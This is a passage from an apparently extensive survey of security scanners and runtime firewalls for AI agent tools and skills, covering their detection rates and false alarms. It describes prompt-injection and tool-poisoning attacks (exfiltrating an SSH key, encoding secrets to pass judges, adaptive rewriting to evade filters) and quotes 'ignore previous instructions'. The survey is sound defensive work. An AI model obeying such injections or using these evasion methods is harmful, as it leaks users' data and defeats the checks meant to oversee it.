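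The September 2025 test ran AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available now. Newer models may do better on misleading text. A bigger limitation is that the test included no harmless servers, so it cannot show how often AI-Infra-Guard raises false alarms.

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They had language models write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours such as stealing files, deleting records or hijacking the processor. They then hid the same malicious functions inside 5,727 real tools and called the results Trojans. The harmless cases were 1,147 repositories of real tools. They ran six detectors: VirusTotal (which submits files to many antivirus engines), the code analysers Bandit and Semgrep, and three scanners made for agent tools. The percentages below are averages over the 13 behaviours or all the harmless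 repositories.

| Detector | Standalone malicious tools caught | Trojans caught | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0% | under 1% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 1% | 43% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 30% | 37% | 1% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Bandit | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| Any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

AI-Infra-Guard and AntGroup's scanner flagged Trojans about as often as they flagged harmless repositories. The comparison is rough because a whole repository contains more code that could be flagged than a single tool does, but it suggests that many of their Trojan detections were false alarms about the original code. Hu and colleagues offer the same explanation for why several detectors did better on Trojans than on standalone tools. Bandit's high recall is also less impressive given that it flagged nearly two thirds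 of the harmless repositories.

Cisco's scanner had the most useful results. It flagged very few harmless repositories, and it caught between 93% and 99% of the standalone tools for each of four behaviours, all of which use the network: sending out the user's data, sending out local files, misusing stolen credentials, and downloading a program. For each of the other nine, it caught 9% or less. It would be reasonable for finding data theft, but a clean result would give almost no assurance about deleted files or corrupted databases.

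Combining all six detectors gave the study's highest accuracy, 81.4%. That number is misleading because 86% of the test cases were malicious, so flagging everything would have scored 86%. Most tools on a marketplace are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 were malicious, and the rates for standalone tools held, the combination would catch 74 and wrongly flag about 6,500 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner would catch 30 and wrongly flag about 60. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found a similar tradeoff among scanners for skills, which either missed nearly all the malicious skills or raised many false alarms.

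### Why the errors run both ways

Many false alarms come from ordinary instructions, because tool descriptions are supposed to tell a model what to do and so often look like injected commands. Cankurt's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* reports that scans of 33 servers produced 27 pattern-matching alerts, of which 6 were genuine concerns. Eight alerts were for prompt injection, and normal directions caused all of them, such as telling the model to call one function before another. Another nine came from a browser tool whose intended functions include taking screenshots and running JavaScript.

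Security software also triggers false alerts because it contains examples of attacks. SpiderRating, which makes a scanner, reports that 55.5% of its alerts on security-themed servers were wrong, compared with 27.0% elsewhere. NorthEcho checked all seven tool-poisoning alerts from a scan of 1,139 servers and found no real attack. Two of the alerts were for security tools whose detection rules quoted the phrase "ignore previous instructions".

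Poisoned descriptions also seem to be rare in public code, so most alerts about them are wrong even when the rules are fairly good. Kraishan's rules found none in 14,353 servers, but they may have missed disguised ones, and a remote server can send an agent a description that isn't in its published code.

Scanners miss attacks mostly because the harmful part is somewhere they do not check. A metadata scanner does not check start-up code, and a code scanner may never receive the text that a remote server returns. Cisco's scanner missed most of the tampered servers in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* partly for this reason. Attackers can also change the wording or structure of an attack until a scanner no longer detects it. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, a generator produced malicious tools and rejected any that were too similar to an earlier one. Each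 working tool still cost only one to three cents with the commercial models they tried. A rule that matches one known sample may therefore be of little use against new ones.

The largest survey, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), found the same problems. Chen and colleagues built MCPZoo, a collection of 64,611 distinct MCP servers, and got more than 37,000 of them running for live testing. Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky, but when Chen and colleagues checked a sample of alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. Because the scanners flag nearly every server, their warnings are little help in choosing between servers.

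Chen and colleagues also found that scanners were inconsistent with one another, so a server's risk label can depend on which scanner was used. On a skill marketplace, *After the Party* found that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings. Some disagreement is reasonable because scanners look for different things, but it makes headline figures about the ecosystem hard to trust. Kraishan's scanner raised a high-severity alert on 11.1% of servers, compared with MCPZoo's 96.89%, and correcting for the scanner's measured precision lowered its figure to about 7.6%. The two studies used different collections of servers, but much of the gap probably comes from what each scanner counts as a risk.

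### The case for scanning anyway

Scanners can still do some things that other tools cannot, mainly because they can check a server before it runs. Malicious start-up code runs as soon as the host launches a server, before the agent has called any tool, so a firewall on tool traffic or a hook before tool calls would act too late. In Zhao and colleagues' test, AI-Infra-Guard caught all ten servers with such code. Scanners such as Agent Scan lack this advantage because they have to launch a server to check it.

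Scanning a few servers is also easy and cheap. According to Snyk, a developer can start Agent Scan with a single command, and it finds the configurations of several common agents automatically. In Zhao and colleagues' test, AI-Infra-Guard took ten minutes and cost about $0.50 per server. That is little for someone installing three servers, but a marketplace would spend about $32,000 to scan 64,611 servers once, and each result would be out of date as soon as its server was updated. Some systems therefore save the expensive step for difficult cases. MCP-Guard, described by Wang and colleagues, starts with fast pattern rules, then uses a trained text classifier, and calls a language model when the classifier is unsure.

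Many software teams automatically test each code change before accepting it, and a scanner can be one of those tests. Kraishan recommends letting only the precise rules block a change, such as the rule for dependencies without a fixed version. For noisy rules, such as command injection, a second program should first trace where the input comes from, so that people do not waste time on alerts that are usually wrong.

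When a scanner finds a real vulnerability, the fix can protect everyone who uses the server. VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws in 39,884 repositories and confirmed each by triggering it. Sun and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers, and 67 have received entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A firewall might have blocked attacks on some of those flaws, but only for people who had installed it.

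## Do scanners agree about which skills are dangerous?

Public skill marketplaces offer the best evidence on whether scanners agree, because several scanners check the same skills there and researchers can collect the results. The MCPZoo survey had already found that scanners for MCP servers were inconsistent with one another, but marketplace data let researchers count how often scanners disagree.

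Most of the data come from two marketplaces. *ClawHub* hosts skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. *Skills.sh* is mainly an index of skills that developers keep on GitHub. Neither has verified labels for which skills are dangerous, so someone has to read a skill to learn which scanner is right about it.

### How often scanners flag the same skills

Holzbauer and colleagues looked at 27,111 Skills.sh skills that five scanners had all analysed. The marketplace uses three of them, made by Snyk, Socket and Gen, and the researchers added Cisco's skill scanner and their own analysis based on GPT-5.3. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on ClawHub: VirusTotal, a static pattern check, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses a language model to look for risky instructions and excessive permissions. *After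 the Party* also covers ClawHub, using VirusTotal, a static check and a scanner based on a language model.

| Study | Skills | Scanners | At least one flagged | All flagged | All, as a share of flagged skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 27,111 | 5 | 8,402 | 33 | 0.4% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 3 | 35,600 | 468 | 1.3% |
| *After the Party* | 61,990 | 3 | 24,148 | 446 | 1.8% |

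Most flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner, 72% in Holzbauer and colleagues' data and 82% in Koc and colleagues'. The two ClawHub snapshots are about three weeks apart, so the figures are closer to one measurement than to two independent ones.

These figures overstate the disagreement, because some scanners flag far more skills than others. In Koc and colleagues' data, SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half the marketplace, while the static check flagged 4,434, so the Jaccard index for the pair could not exceed 13.5%. It was 10.4%, the highest of any pair. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static check flagged, compared with the 49% expected by chance. The low index mostly reflects the tens of thousands of skills that only SkillSpector flagged.

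Correcting for chance does not remove this problem. Koc and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.08 for this pair, but with such unequal numbers of flags it could not have exceeded about 0.14.

VirusTotal and the static check disagree more deeply. They flagged similar numbers of skills (5,225 and 4,434), but only 586 skills were on both lists, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

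### What the 24,148 flagged listings are

In *After the Party*, at least one of the three scanners flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 listings, but all three flagged only 446 of those (1.8%). They disagreed on the other 23,702, or 38% of all listings. The language-model scanner alone flagged 15,874, about two thirds of the flagged listings. Because VirusTotal flagged fewer than 5,000 listings, the possible overlap was again limited, here to at most about a fifth of the 24,148.

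A flag in this study means that a scanner called a listing either "suspicious" or "malicious", and nearly all the flags were "suspicious". The language-model scanner called 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal called 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious. The flags therefore don't show that ClawHub has 24,148 dangerous skills, each caught by the scanner suited to it.

*After the Party* also includes a hand-checked sample; the other two marketplace studies have none large enough to be useful. Two reviewers with experience in software security read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and judged whether each raised a definite concern that a person should look into. They then discussed their disagreements. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills whose files could be matched exactly to an archived copy, and the published rates are weighted to represent that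 pool. The last row below is calculated from those rates.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 61% | 67% | 19% |
| Static check | 22% | 75% | 5% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 15% |
| Any of the three | 65% | 57% | 31% |

Of the 122 skills in the pool that at least one scanner flagged, about 70 deserved a closer look and about 52 were false alarms. Reviewers had concerns about 24% of the 154 skills that no scanner had flagged, or about 37.

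Running all three scanners was hardly better than running only the best one, the language-model scanner. VirusTotal and the static check flagged about 25 skills that it had not, but only four or five of those flags were correct. If the scanners were complementary, the extra flags should have found many more real problems.

These rates apply only to 276 skills, not to the whole marketplace, and their margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for the static check's precision is 57% to 92%, so the table does not show that the static check is more precise than the language-model scanner. The reviewers also considered privacy and money concerns, not just malice. A skill that deserves review may still be harmless, which is another reason not to read 24,148 as a count of dangerous skills.

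### Why the lists differ

Two scanners can flag different skills because they look for different threats, read different material, set different thresholds, or make mistakes. Counts of overlapping flags don't show which of these causes are responsible. The hand-checked sample in *After the Party* gives a partial answer, since over 40% of the flagged skills in its pool were false alarms by the reviewers' standard. But the sample doesn't explain why VirusTotal passed some skills that worried the reviewers. Those skills may have had problems that antivirus engines don't look for, or problems the engines should have caught.

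Labelled tests can fill part of this gap. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) ran scanners on 703 malicious skills collected from the wild. VirusTotal caught 99% of the 609 that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. This difference comes from which threats VirusTotal looks for, so it would persist however well VirusTotal worked.

Koc and colleagues found a similar division on ClawHub. Of the 206 skills that the marketplace's automated review called malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 it called suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. Some of this pattern may be circular, because a language model issued the review's verdicts after reading the scanners' results. The individual cases still make sense, though. For example, one skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files got a risk score of 100 from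 SkillSpector and a clean verdict from the review. Using the login from the user's desktop app is a real risk, but the skill does so openly. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) likewise found that when SkillSpector flagged a software-engineering skill on ClawHub and VirusTotal did not, the skill tended to have problems such as overly broad instructions and unclear permissions.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from six scanners, run on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, to sort their misses by cause. Some misses came from incomplete input. Cisco's scanner sends a skill's contents to a language model but leaves out anything over a size limit. In 66 of its misses, neither its rules nor the model detected the attack, and in 39 of those the model had not received the skill's main instructions.

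Thresholds explained many more disagreements. When scanners that use a language model missed a malicious skill, they had usually detected the harmful part but rated it too low to block the skill or dismissed it on review. This accounted for between 64% and 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, for example, found instructions in a finance skill to bias company valuations, then dismissed the finding as a compliance issue. Two scanners can therefore detect the same thing in a skill and still be counted as disagreeing.

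The share of skills a scanner flags also depends on the threshold. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's reports on about 84,500 ClawHub skills. SkillSpector reported at least one finding of low severity or above for 91% of them and at least one of high severity or above for 50%, and it recommended against installing 46%. A researcher could count any of these results as a flag, and that choice would change the measured overlap with other scanners.

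A single broad rule can have a similar effect. *SkillSecurer* (2026) examined 954 popular skills on Skills.sh, of which Snyk flagged 326, Gen 68 and Socket 58. For 169 of Snyk's 326, the only warning was that the skill exposes the agent to third-party content. The warning is reasonable because such content can carry prompt injection, but it applies to any skill that reads web pages. Without this rule, Snyk would have flagged 157 skills.

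The same scanner's flag rate can also differ widely between studies. Holzbauer and colleagues reported in March that VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. The figure was 8% in Koc and colleagues' snapshot from the end of May. The marketplace had roughly quadrupled in size between the two studies, which may also have counted different VirusTotal labels as flags. Neither study explains the gap, which is larger than many of the differences between scanners.

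Some of the disagreement between scanners is noise. Yang and colleagues ran four scanners three times each with identical settings. On 129 skills from real marketplaces, SkillSpector changed its verdict at least once for 57% of skills, AI-Infra-Guard for 64%, and Cisco's scanner for 16%. These were hard cases, because an earlier study had labelled all of them malicious and Yang and colleagues judged 34 to be harmless. The scanners also used Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, and a stronger model might give more consistent verdicts. Still, a scanner whose verdicts often change between runs will also disagree with other scanners, whatever each one is designed to detect. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this inconsistency, because it barely changed from run to run.

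### When to require agreement

Holzbauer and colleagues' work suggests that acting only when two scanners agree can still produce mostly false alarms. They took skills that Cisco's scanner had rated a high or critical risk and that their GPT-5.3 analysis had also flagged, which gave 8,153 pairs of a skill and a GitHub repository containing it. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and obtained the full repository for 2,887. A language model compared each skill with the documentation and code around it. Only 15 of the 2,887, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

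That figure is probably too low. In all 15 cases, the skill fits its repository but the repository itself looks suspicious, so the count might miss malicious skills added to legitimate projects. The model read at most 200 lines of the skill and the project's README, plus 100 lines from each of up to three other files, and an attacker can write a convincing README. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless, but with a sample that small, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as 15%. The sample also excludes ClawHub, where attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills in early 2026. Even so, most of the skills that both scanners flagged were probably harmless.

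Two scanners can easily raise the same false alarm. Yang and colleagues traced false alarms to 2,790 findings, 36% of which involved access to credentials or local files. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key (a password for a program) to the service that had issued the key, which is how such keys are normally used. If two scanners flag any use of credentials, they will both flag that skill, and the second flag is no further evidence that the skill is dangerous.

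Agreement between tools is more useful when they make different mistakes. Guo and colleagues tested this on 3,944 malicious skills, most generated for the study and confirmed by running them in a sandbox, and 4,000 popular skills presumed harmless. The best single scanner, from the software company Sentry, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 23% of the popular ones. Guo and colleagues required two more tools to agree with it, one built to detect malicious software packages and one to detect prompt injection. With the best choice of tools, the false alarm rate fell to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but the tools caught only about 36% of the malicious skills.

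Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. At those rates, Sentry's scanner alone would catch 98 and wrongly flag about 2,300. Requiring all three tools to agree would catch 36 and wrongly flag about 140. A marketplace that removes skills automatically might require all three to agree and have human reviewers check skills flagged by only one or two. A company deciding what to install on its own machines would probably prefer Sentry's scanner alone, since it can choose another skill if a safe one is flagged.

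Requiring tools to agree before flagging a skill misses the most malicious skills when the tools look for different threats. In Guo and colleagues' tests, some pairs of a package scanner and a prompt-injection detector raised no false alarms but caught only 3% to 5% of malicious skills. The package scanner looks for malicious code and the prompt-injection detector for malicious instructions, and few skills set off both. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 150 skills that had a malicious verdict. Requiring SkillSpector to confirm those flags would have discarded at least 136 of them.

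A VirusTotal detection of known malware may therefore be worth acting on without other evidence. In Guo and colleagues' test, VirusTotal flagged only 4 of the 4,000 harmless skills, partly because all of them had already passed ClawHub's security screening, which includes VirusTotal. In *After the Party*, about half of VirusTotal's flags were wrong, but most of its flags were only "suspicious". It would be sensible to treat a "suspicious" label differently from a detection of known malware.

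Two scanners may flag the same skill for different reasons. *SkillSecurer* tested Cisco's scanner, using Claude Sonnet 5, on 165 skills with a planted attack. The scanner flagged all 165, but its findings pointed to the attack in only about 79% of them. The rest were flagged for other issues, such as vague descriptions or missing permission lists. A reviewer should check that both scanners cite the same lines before counting a second flag as confirmation.

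Agreement that a skill is clean can be even less informative. *MaliciousSkillBench* ran Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector, without their language models, on skills from sources held back for testing. Cisco's scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills and SkillSpector caught none, so the two wrongly agreed that nearly all of them were clean.

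## How do runtime firewalls work, and what do they stop?

Unlike a scanner, a runtime firewall works while someone waits for the agent's result, so it has to be fast as well as accurate. It can also use information that no scanner has, such as the user's request and the exact arguments of a tool call. A firewall's placement in the system determines how much of this information it receives.

### Three positions

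The simplest place for a firewall is around the whole agent, where it checks the user's message before the agent reads it and the agent's answer before the user does. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber runs in production. A language model compares each message with a list of the agent's intended tasks, with a median delay of 95 milliseconds. In the paper's tests, it let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and blocked about 3.6% of legitimate ones. A list of forbidden requests let through 49% of the messages it should have blocked, mostly harmless requests unrelated to the agent's job.

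A firewall in this position receives only the request and the answer, not what happens between them. Pal and colleagues therefore leave poisoned tools and web pages with injected instructions out of their tests. In the note-taking example, their firewall would receive an ordinary request to save a meeting summary and an ordinary reply confirming that it was saved.

A firewall can also sit inside the harness, between the agent and its tools, where it receives every proposed call with its arguments and every result before the model reads it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call the host application the last programmable control point before a tool runs. A firewall here could catch both the agent reading the SSH key and the note that contains the key. It still can't detect what a remote server does with the data sent to it. When the Postmark server secretly copied users' emails to an attacker, the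 agent's calls to the server would have looked like ordinary requests to send mail.

The third position is a proxy or gateway on the network. *MCPXKIT* (2025) gives the examples of Invariant's gateway and MCP Guardian, which combines pattern filters with authentication, rate limits and logging. A gateway can protect many agents without changes to their code, but it misses calls to the agent's built-in tools. It often doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't check whether a call fits the task.

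### Filtering text, then checking the goal

LlamaFirewall is an open-source system that Meta uses in production. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues explain it in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) using the example of a travel-planning agent that opens a review site. The page contains an attacker's hidden instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to another address.

1. PromptGuard 2, a small trained classifier, reads the page. If it detects an injection, LlamaFirewall drops the page from the context.
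2. If PromptGuard misses the injection, AlignmentCheck may still catch its effects. AlignmentCheck is a language model that compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. Summarising the chat history is not part of planning a trip, so LlamaFirewall stops the agent before it sends anything.

A third part, CodeShield, checks code that an agent writes for insecure patterns, such as a database query that includes untrusted input, and rejects the code until the agent fixes it. On hand-labelled samples, it found 79% of insecure code with 96% precision. At Meta, it handles about 90% of inputs in under 70 milliseconds. CodeShield mostly catches unintentional mistakes, so it is little help in detecting whether an attacker has taken over the agent.

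Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the first two parts on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with injections planted in tool outputs.

| Protection | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together, PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck stopped 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They also kept the agents from finishing about a tenth of the tasks they would otherwise have completed, nearly all because of AlignmentCheck, which is also much slower than PromptGuard. If the two made their mistakes independently, about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded, but the actual rate was higher.

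These figures come from replaying stored runs, not from live agents. If either part flagged a run, the test counted the attack as stopped or the task as failed. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) explains that a live agent might find a way around a block, which would make the real attack success rate higher, or recover and finish the user's task, which would make the real completion rate higher.

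The first version of PromptGuard was designed to detect any text that might redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it couldn't account for what the user wanted. Meta narrowed the second version to detect only explicit tricks, such as "ignore previous instructions". In Meta's private test, this version caught 97.5% of English attacks at a setting that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

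An injection that avoids such phrases may get through. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) ran three AgentDojo banking tasks with and without PromptGuard, and the agent behaved identically. In all four attacked runs where it read the injection, it made an unauthorised transfer in the simulated bank. The test was very small and did not include AlignmentCheck, but it shows that a text classifier may contribute little on its own.

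### Cheap checks first

Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, describe the three stages of MCP-Guard, the proxy that saves its expensive checks for difficult cases.

1. Pattern rules look for signs such as paths to SSH keys, shell commands and suspicious tags. This takes about 2 milliseconds. A match blocks the message immediately, so Xing and colleagues tuned the rules to avoid false alarms. The rules have 98% precision but catch only 39% of attacks.
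2. A trained classifier reads text that the rules let through. It takes about 55 milliseconds.
3. A language model then judges the text as safe, unsafe or unsure. If it is unsure, the classifier's score decides.

The first two stages together caught 94.0% of attacks with 96.0% precision. Adding GPT-4o-mini as the third stage raised the share of attacks caught to 99.5%, but lowered precision to 91.5% and increased the average delay from 49 to 506 milliseconds. In these results, the language model increased false alarms, although Xing and colleagues present it partly as a way to reduce them. Precision averaged 81.8% across the eight models they tried.

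The published rates imply a test set of about 430 attacks and 620 harmless descriptions. On that set, GPT-4o-mini caught about 24 more attacks and raised about 23 more false alarms, which seems acceptable, but attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic. If 100 of 10,000 messages were attacks, at the same rates it would catch about 6 more attacks and raise about 370 more false alarms. A company might do better to stop at the second stage, or use the third only for tools that can do serious damage.

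The test also used labelled text rather than working agents, so it doesn't measure attack success rate or lost tasks. The classifier's training and test examples came from the same collection, so its accuracy on new attacks is probably lower. MCP-Guard would have a good chance of catching the note-taking server's edited description when the harness loads it, especially if the new sentence names the folder that holds the key.

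### Blocking a call without ending the task

When LlamaFirewall detects an attack, it can stop the agent. That protects the user's data but leaves the user's task unfinished, so an attacker who can't steal anything can still prevent the agent from working. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead blocks the unsafe call and lets the agent continue.

Before each tool call, a judge model with 7 billion parameters receives the user's request, the history, the tool definitions and the proposed call. It assesses whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack in the history, and how dangerous the call is. If the model judges the call unsafe, the agent receives this assessment instead of the tool's result and can choose another action.

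In one ToolSafe example, a user asked an agent to summarise the day's appointments, but one calendar entry contained an instruction to send an email. Without protection, the agent sent the email and never gave the summary. With ToolSafe, the agent received a warning that sending an email had nothing to do with the request, and it then summarised the three appointments.

Mou and colleagues compared the two approaches on live AgentDojo runs under attack, with GPT-4o as the agent.

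| Protection | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| LlamaFirewall, with GPT-4o-mini checking alignment | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| LlamaFirewall, with ToolSafe's judge checking alignment | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| ToolSafe | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The last two rows use the same judge, so the difference in completed tasks comes mostly from what happens after it detects a problem. Giving the agent feedback doubled the number of completed tasks with almost no loss of security. The gain was smaller with Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, which completed 42.7% of tasks with feedback and 36.5% without.

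Once an injection appears in the history, many judges flag even harmless calls that come after it. On recorded AgentDojo calls, GPT-4o flagged every harmful call but also about 62% of the safe ones. ToolSafe's judge flagged 89% of the harmful calls and about 7% of the safe ones.

That comparison counts a middle verdict, "controversial", as a flag. If only "unsafe" counts, ToolSafe's judge catches 53% of harmful calls, while GPT-4o catches 99% but also flags about 21% of safe ones. A team that uses ToolSafe and blocks only calls rated "unsafe" would therefore lose much of its protection.

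Each check takes about 1.4 seconds, which adds up over a long task, and the feedback makes the agent's context 36% to 89% longer. The GPT-4o agent offset some of this overhead because it needed fewer steps when it stopped pursuing the attacker's goals. Mou and colleagues also warn that an agent may not fully take the feedback into account.

### Two simple firewalls with nearly perfect scores

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a much simpler design that uses an ordinary language model with two fixed prompts and no special training.

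Before a tool call, the *Minimizer* receives the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes any data the tool doesn't need from the arguments. After the call, the *Sanitizer* receives the user's task and the tool's result, and rewrites the result without any suspicious instructions. The agent sees only this rewritten result.

The Sanitizer did most of the work. The results below are for GPT-4o.

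| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Sanitizer | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after adding the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% → 64.3% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0% | 51.7% → 59.1% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, but Agent Security Bench still counts 16.3% of attacks as successful. They attribute these to attack tools whose actions look harmless. The Sanitizer leaves such tools alone, but the benchmark counts any use of them as a successful attack.

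The Minimizer alone was less successful, leaving an 18.2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, mainly because it helps only when an attacker is trying to extract data. It also removed information that tools needed. With both firewalls running, attack success stayed at zero, but the agent completed only 58.4% of tasks without attacks. Because the Sanitizer alone had already reduced attack success to zero, the test couldn't show whether adding the Minimizer improves security. It might still limit the damage from an injection that the Sanitizer misses.

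Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer caught 99.5% of injections on AgentDojo and raised no false alarms. But they also examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the Sanitizer, and found that it had removed text the agent needed in two of them. They blamed the other seven on the agent's own mistakes. Running AgentDojo without attacks took more than three times as long with the Sanitizer. Under attack, it was still 2.5 times faster than CaMeL, a more complex defence that restricts how data can flow through the agent, on the two groups of tasks where they compared them.

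### Why they blamed the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the success of such a simple defence as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy. They also found mistakes in the benchmarks' scoring.

In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information that the agent needs. If the attacker's text replaces the amounts on a bill, the agent can't pay the bill correctly even if it ignores the attack. Some checks are also too strict. One task asks the agent to send an article summary to a colleague, and the checker requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox. If an injection also gets the agent to send that colleague a link, the agent gets no credit for the summary. With such problems corrected, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 72.2% of tasks under attack, up from 60.9%.

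Agent Security Bench has a more serious flaw. It adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan even when the agent didn't choose it, then counts use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3% without any defence. The benchmark also judges whether the agent completed a task by checking which tools it called, so an agent can get a perfect score by calling every available tool, in any order, if none of them belongs to the attacker.

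InjecAgent doesn't measure whether an agent completes its task, so a defence that blocked everything would look ideal. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench scores in future work, and they released a corrected version of AgentDojo. Their criticism also weakens some of the evidence for other firewalls; Mou and colleagues, for example, used Agent Security Bench for part of their evaluation.

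Perfect scores could mean that the attacks were weak or that the Sanitizer was very good, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran a harder test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They began with a standard attack. If that failed, they tried injections disguised as routine, trustworthy information. If those failed too, a language model that knew about the defence rewrote the attack up to ten times, using feedback from each attempt.

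The standard attack never succeeded against the Sanitizer, but the disguised injections succeeded in 12.5% of cases and the rewritten ones in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. Attacks succeeded far more often, in 75.5% of cases, against PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to find and delete injections. In a separate case, an attacker's instruction was in an unusual text encoding. The Sanitizer recognised the encoding as suspicious, but then translated the instruction into plain English and passed it to the agent.

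### Attackers who adapt

Attackers don't need to know which firewall they are facing. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, built an attacker that observes only whether each attempt succeeds. A language model studies the results so far, guesses why some attempts failed and writes a new injection, for six rounds. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent, this greatly increased attack success for three filters that check or clean tool results:

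- PIGuard, a trained classifier, went from 0% to 28.0%.
- ProtectAI's classifier went from 7.2% to 15.4%.
- DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean text much as the Sanitizer does, went from 12.6% to 33.4%.

Even these rates may be too low, because a real attacker may have more than six tries. When *AttriGuard* (2026) gave its attacker 500 queries per case instead of 200, attacks succeeded noticeably more often against earlier defences, but not against AttriGuard, the defence the paper proposes.

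The model also matters. PIGuard's rate rose only to 4.6% when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 0.3% of the time without any firewall. Measuring a firewall's effect therefore requires testing the same agent without it. Most tests in this section used models that are now at least one generation old, and a newer agent may start from a much lower rate.

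Filters can also make agents complete fewer tasks. When there was no attack, PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the task completion rate by a quarter to a half on every model that Ma and colleagues tested. *CT0* (2026) found a similar drop with a different guard, which reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64 but also reduced completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even these figures may understate how much filters interfere with legitimate tasks. Older benchmarks contain few useful instructions from third parties, so a filter can do well by removing every instruction it finds. Real websites contain many useful instructions, such as a checkout page's message to log in first. *AgentDyn* includes instructions like this in 60 longer tasks, and agents using PIGuard or ProtectAI completed almost none of the tasks.

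### What a content judge cannot know

The checkout example points to a problem that better training can't fully solve, because the same sentence can be helpful in one place and malicious in another. Li and colleagues note that an instruction in a website's official interface is generally more trustworthy than one in a user review. A firewall that receives only the text, without its source, can't make that distinction.

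The distinction is also harder to make when the user lets outside text decide what to do. If the user writes "Please do all the tasks on my to-do list" and links to the list, an attacker can add an item that looks like all the others. Ma and colleagues found that filters work worst on such tasks. Under their adaptive attack, PIGuard let through 54% of attacks on these tasks, compared with 17% when the user had specified everything.

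Other calls are harmful because of facts that aren't in the conversation. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The agent proposes a payment with the right amount and purpose but the wrong account. A judge can read the whole conversation and miss the problem because it doesn't have the company's list of approved suppliers. *guardscope* (2026) cites several attacks in which the agent stays within its authority and still does harm.

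The note-taking example shows that a firewall's protection depends on what it receives. The Sanitizer would probably miss the attack, because it cleans only tool results and the malicious sentence is in a tool's description. Bhagwatkar and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy. The Minimizer would receive the `save_note` call with the key in it and might remove the key. But it also reads the tool's description, which now falsely lists the key as necessary for synchronisation, so it might leave the key in.

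ToolSafe has a better chance because its judge receives the history, which would show that the user asked for a meeting summary and that the agent opened a private key. A judge that received only the `save_note` call might still recognise a key in its usual format. But if the agent had encoded the key first, the call would contain only an odd string of characters, with nothing to show that it came from a secret file.

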